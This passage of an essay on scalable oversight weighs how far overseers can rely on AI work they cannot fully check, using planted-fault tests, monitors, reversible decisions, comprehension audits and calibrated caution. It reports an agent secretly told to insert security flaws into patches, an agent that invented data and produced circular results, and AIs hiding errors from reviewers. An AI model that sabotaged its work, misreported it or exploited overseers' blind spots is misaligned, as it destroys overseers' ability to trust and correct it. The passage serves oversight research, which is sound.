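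Christiano and colleagues recognise that AI assistants might be too untrustworthy to improve people's understanding, and mention debate as one of several possible remedies. A debate can include teaching. If one AI teaches the accountant about as-treated analysis, a rival gains by explaining immortal time bias. A lesson also has an advantage over an argument about the disputed file, because it can be given beforehand, using old cases with known answers. But both rivals may lack the concept, and if they teach conflicting lessons, the accountant has to decide which to believe.

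### Testing a lesson on fresh cases

The accountant could settle this by testing which lesson leads to better predictions. Suppose someone with no stake in the dispute collects 20 old analyses, each claiming that a drug saves lives. Later randomised trials confirmed ten of the claims and refuted the other ten. The accountant tries to identify the confirmed claims without seeing the trial results.

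| What the accountant has learned | Confirmed claims accepted | Refuted claims rejected | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| As-treated analysis is an accepted method | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Distrust every analysis | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Check that both groups were counted from the same day | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 85% |

Someone guessing would get at least 17 of the 20 right only about once in 800 attempts, so the accountant has good reason to keep the last lesson. Half the claims are true, so a lesson that teaches only general suspicion doesn't raise the score. General suspicion is all that opposing experts seemed to give mock jurors.

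Someone other than the teacher should choose the cases, because the teacher could pick ones that suit its lesson. The learner's predictions also have to depend on the lesson. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes tests in which an AI had to predict another model's verdicts, sometimes with the help of explanations. On film reviews, the AI nearly always gave the correct verdict on the review, regardless of the explanations, because that was easier to work out than the other model's verdict. An accountant who remembered the results of famous drug trials could likewise score well without using the new concept. Testing a second group that hadn't had the lesson would show how much of the score came from what people already knew.

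Christiano and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version called imitative generalization. A computer would search for the change to a person's understanding of the world that led to the best predictions. But the most accurate understanding might not include familiar ideas. Someone who adopted it could predict every frame of the vault's video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues hope people could match the new ideas to the old ones, perhaps much faster than they could have discovered the new ideas themselves, but have no general procedure for doing so.

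A prediction test can't directly reveal a concept that the teacher left out, but wrong predictions can be a sign that one is missing. After the lesson on starting dates, the accountant still gets three of the 20 cases wrong, and can ask the rival teacher to explain those three. This works only for faults in the original analyses that the later trials didn't also have.

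## How far to rely on work that cannot be fully checked

Every method so far misses some faults, and the overseer still has to decide whether to use the work. Even after the lesson on starting dates, the accountant misjudged three of the 20 old analyses. The more of the possible faults an overseer could have named, the more a clean inspection should reassure them.

### What a clean inspection is worth

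Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 analyses, 50 of which contain a serious fault. The overseer catches 80% of the faults that are of a kind she knows, and she never rejects a sound analysis.

| | Faulty analyses she rejects | Faulty analyses she passes | Risk in a passed analysis | Relying pays if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows every kind of fault | 40 | 10 of 960 | 1.0% | 95 times the gain |
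| Half the faults are of kinds she doesn't know | 20 | 30 of 980 | 3.1% | 32 times the gain |
| Every fault is where she can't look | 0 | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% | 19 times the gain |

The last column compares the harm from relying on a faulty analysis with the gain from relying on a sound one. If r is the risk in a passed analysis, relying pays on average when:

cost of a failure ÷ gain from a success < (1 − r) ÷ r

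An overseer who knows every kind of fault ends up with 950 successes and ten failures, so relying on the work does no net harm as long as each failure does at most 95 times as much harm as a success does good. If someone has used knowledge of her habits to hide every fault, inspecting the work leaves the risk at 5%.

The three risks look similar but can lead to different decisions. If the loss from a failure would be 60 times the gain from a success, she should rely on work that passes her checks only if she knows every kind of fault. These averages are useful for someone who makes many decisions of similar size, but they are a poor guide when a single failure could be ruinous.

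### One inspection record, three possible risks

A clean inspection looks the same to the overseer whichever row of the table describes her situation. She can't work out the row from a long record of inspections either, because in practice she doesn't know how many analyses were faulty to begin with. If she has rejected 20 out of 1,000, all for good reasons, she still doesn't know how many of the other 980 were faulty.

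| Faulty analyses among the 1,000 | Share of faults of kinds she knows | Faulty analyses she rejects | Faulty analyses among the 980 she passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 20 | 5 (0.5%) |
| 50 | 50% | 20 | 30 (3.1%) |
| 100 | 25% | 20 | 80 (8.2%) |

Her records would be identical in all three cases, though the remaining risk is 16 times higher in the last than in the first. To tell them apart, she needs to know what share of all faults she catches, but her inspections show only how many she caught.

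### Planting faults to measure what gets through

Someone else can estimate that share by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the overseer finds. If she finds 40 out of 100, her 20 rejections probably came from a total of about 50 real faults (20 ÷ 0.4), and about 3% of the work she passed is faulty. This estimate is rough because, with 100 planted faults, her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the faulty share of the work she passed could be between about 2% and 5%.

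Human reviewers tend to miss most of the errors planted to test them. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which a medical journal added nine major errors to each of three trial reports and invited 607 peer reviewers to assess them. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught a similar share of planted errors, between a quarter and a third.

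When a checker is tested on planted faults, its score depends heavily on who chooses them. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that traces every number in a scientific report back to its source. The program flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. A tester who had planted only disagreements would have given the program a perfect score.

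An overseer who plants her own faults has the same problem, because she can only choose kinds she already knows. Outside experts with different training might include immortal time bias. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds planted. They also recommend including sound work and counting false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. Their measure of skill combines the two rates:

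d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A reviewer who rejects 5% of sound work scores 1.64 if she catches half the faults and 2.93 if she catches 90%. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to tell these two reviewers apart but not to detect a gradual loss of skill.

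AI reviewers catch more errors than people did in the medical tests, but they all miss some of the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important text. Of the systems tested between March and June 2026, the best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that all measures had been reported. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers.

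Litvak also considered using such results to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch a tenth of the planted errors of some type, the real number should be about ten times what they find. The method fails for a type that nobody catches, because zero findings multiplied by any number is still zero. Planting such errors can show that reviewers miss them, but not how common they are in real work. To learn that, experts would have to examine a random sample of work that has already passed review. If they checked 100 analyses and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% contained a fault they would recognise. Neither method would detect faults that the experts have no concept of.

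### Making a failure cost less

An overseer who can't reduce the risk of failure may be able to reduce the harm it does. Limiting how the AI's work is used helps when it removes a larger share of the harm than of the gain. For example, a hospital could use the AI's analysis to choose which drug to test next, but not to replace a treatment that already works. Approving a drug for 1,000 patients instead of 100,000 shrinks the gain and the harm in the same proportion, so the approval is no more justified than before.

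Keeping a decision reversible also reduces the harm from a failure, provided that something triggers the reversal. Suppose the harm from a faulty approval builds up steadily over eight years to 60 times the benefit of a sound one. If the approval lapses after two years unless a randomised trial supports it, the harm reaches only 15 times the benefit. That is low enough to justify approval even by an overseer who can't see any of the faults, though the trials cost money. If the approval instead continues until somebody notices a problem, and people notice within two years only half the time, the harm averages 37.5 times the benefit, which is too much for an overseer who doesn't know half the kinds of fault.

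If each failure cancels the gain from 60 sound analyses, an overseer who knows only half the kinds of failure should refuse all the work. If an expert supplies the missing concepts, 1,000 analyses bring 950 gains and ten failures that cancel 600 of them, leaving 350. It would therefore be worth paying the expert up to about a third of the gain from a sound analysis for each one inspected. This assumes that the overseer knows which kind of expert to call.

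### Adjusting caution after each failure

Choosing a level of caution in advance is hard when nobody knows how reliable the overseers are. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting it as the results come in. An AI agent suggests several actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker AI overseers score every action, and D is the total amount by which their scores for an action differ from their scores for the default. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of:

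U − λ × D

U is the agent's own rating of the action, and λ sets the level of caution. After each action, the system updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

Here harm is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run share of harmful actions can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The overseers' scores only have to change when an action departs from the default, and no overseer has to name a fault.

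In the main test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 programming problems. The researchers secretly told it to insert a security flaw into about half of its most thorough patches. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the patches, each seeing only four other files from the project.

| Setting | Problems solved | Patches with an inserted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the quickest patch, the safe default | 12.0% | 0% |
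| Target of 5% | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Target of 25% | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| No limits | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but that doesn't mean the targets were worth choosing. Compared with always using the default, the method with a 5% target solved 2.3 more problems per hundred but let through five flaws. That trade is worthwhile only if a flaw does less than about half as much harm as a solved problem does good. The test was deliberately harsh because the agent had orders to sabotage its work, and the trade should be better with an agent that has no such orders.

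The method requires people to know a safe default and to recognise harm afterwards, but an overseer with a concept gap may not be able to recognise the harm. If the accountant learns about only half of the harmful approvals, the true rate of harm could settle at twice the target. If the accountant never learns of any, λ falls after every approval and the system steadily becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates late reports of harm and random errors that cancel out on average, but those results do not cover an overseer who consistently overlooks one kind of harm. They also consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

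### Pausing when people stop understanding the work

Another approach is to test whether the people responsible for the work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors select a piece of research at an AI company and question the people who directed it. They would have to explain the design, code, process and results at short notice, without using AI to produce their answers. If none of them could explain an important part, the company would pause further development and any release that depends on it until they could.

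Auditors don't need to examine everything to discover that understanding is slipping. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90.

The case for audits rests partly on a study of code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its starting level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though they can also read code carefully without commenting. Nobody has yet tried the audits at a leading AI company.

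The proposal relies on auditors who know as much as specialists in the subject. Even then, a team can pass with a faulty result, because under the grading rules "errors of scientific judgment are not comprehension failures". A researcher who directed the drug analysis could correctly explain how it sorted the patients and calculated the percentages without having heard of immortal time bias. An auditor who knew about the bias could mention it in the recommendations, but wouldn't fail the researcher for it. The audits can therefore show that people no longer know what the AI did, but are less suited to showing that they lack a concept needed to judge it.

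People can also lose skills. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI assistance became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the fall. Nuclear regulators in the United States require operators who work fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in a quarter to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI work, including regular tests without the AI. Practice would maintain the checks these people already know, but it wouldn't teach them new ones.

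### Building expert standards into an automated grader

Experts who can write down how they judge don't have to be present for every inspection. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed senior specialists about specific AI answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of examples, and the researchers adjusted an automated grader until it reproduced those labels. An overseer could then use the grader without understanding the standards. For the drug trial, epidemiologists could include a rule that both groups must be counted from the same day.

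Goldfarb and colleagues tested this on the sources that AI systems cite when answering questions about the news. The grader scored 0.79 at identifying the sources that experts considered bad, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI systems that wrote their own standards scored 0.30 and 0.03. But those systems never saw the experts' definition of a bad source, which included anything from a state-controlled outlet, so some of the gap may come from not knowing the definition rather than from lacking expertise.

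The grader can only cover concepts that the experts already have and remember to mention. Researchers also have to repeat the process for each new field. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as truth, and that another equally qualified panel might set different standards. When their experts disagreed, a senior expert or a majority vote decided the label, so the grader learned a definite answer even to questions that divided the experts.

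### Questions that divide the experts

Some of the most important decisions about AI may depend on work that cannot be fully checked. Bowkis and colleagues consider a company that uses AI agents to research how to make the next generation of agents safe. Before releasing the new agents, the company has to estimate how likely they are to be scheming. Debate and similar methods would divide this problem into smaller ones, but some of those would still require difficult judgments. For example, if researchers had trained a small model to scheme and found a way to detect the scheming, experts could reasonably disagree about how much that reveals about a far more capable agent.

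Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in safety research. Combining the answers is difficult too. Suppose the company starts with even odds that an agent is scheming, and ten studies each halve those odds. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the risk is about 5%:

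(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 50%) ≈ 5%

Even if every study were accurate about what it measured, the company would still underestimate the risk by a factor of 50. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. A company can't safely wait for those results with a scheming agent, because they might come only after the agent had caused a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a planted-fault test for this kind of research. One team would instruct an AI to hide errors in papers, and another would look for them with AI assistance. The AI might choose errors that no human tester would think of, which would make the test more realistic than one designed entirely by people. The test would not show how often such errors arise when nobody asks for them.

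### What caution costs

Refusing all work that nobody fully understands also means losing sound work. An overseer who knows half the kinds of fault would avoid 30 failures by refusing all 1,000 analyses, but would give up 950 sound ones. If a failure does ten times as much harm as a sound analysis does good, refusing them all loses the net benefit of 650 sound analyses. Refusal can also be unsafe, because some of the analyses might concern drugs that save lives.

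Caution sometimes reduces an agent's performance very little. Overman and Bayati also tested their method on text-based adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying or causing harm. In one game, a 15% target reduced the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the agent scored about as many points as it did without limits.

Understanding the work takes time that could go into finishing it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and could use an AI agent. The data didn't record who had left, so the agent tended to invent that information from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. The resulting accuracy of above 90% was meaningless. This happened in 11 of the 15 submissions that included a trained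 model. Two of the data-science experts noticed the circularity in their own model, and none of the novices did.

The seven participants who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could assess. One expert answered every question about the work correctly but had completed only an eighth of the task. Better understanding didn't clearly make the work more valid, as the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The groups were small, and the original task allowed several days, so a longer deadline might have let participants understand their work and still finish more of it.

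Catching the main fault required only some of that understanding. Everyone's instructions stated that the data didn't show who had left. A participant who asked what the agent had used instead could have found the circularity without studying the rest of the work.
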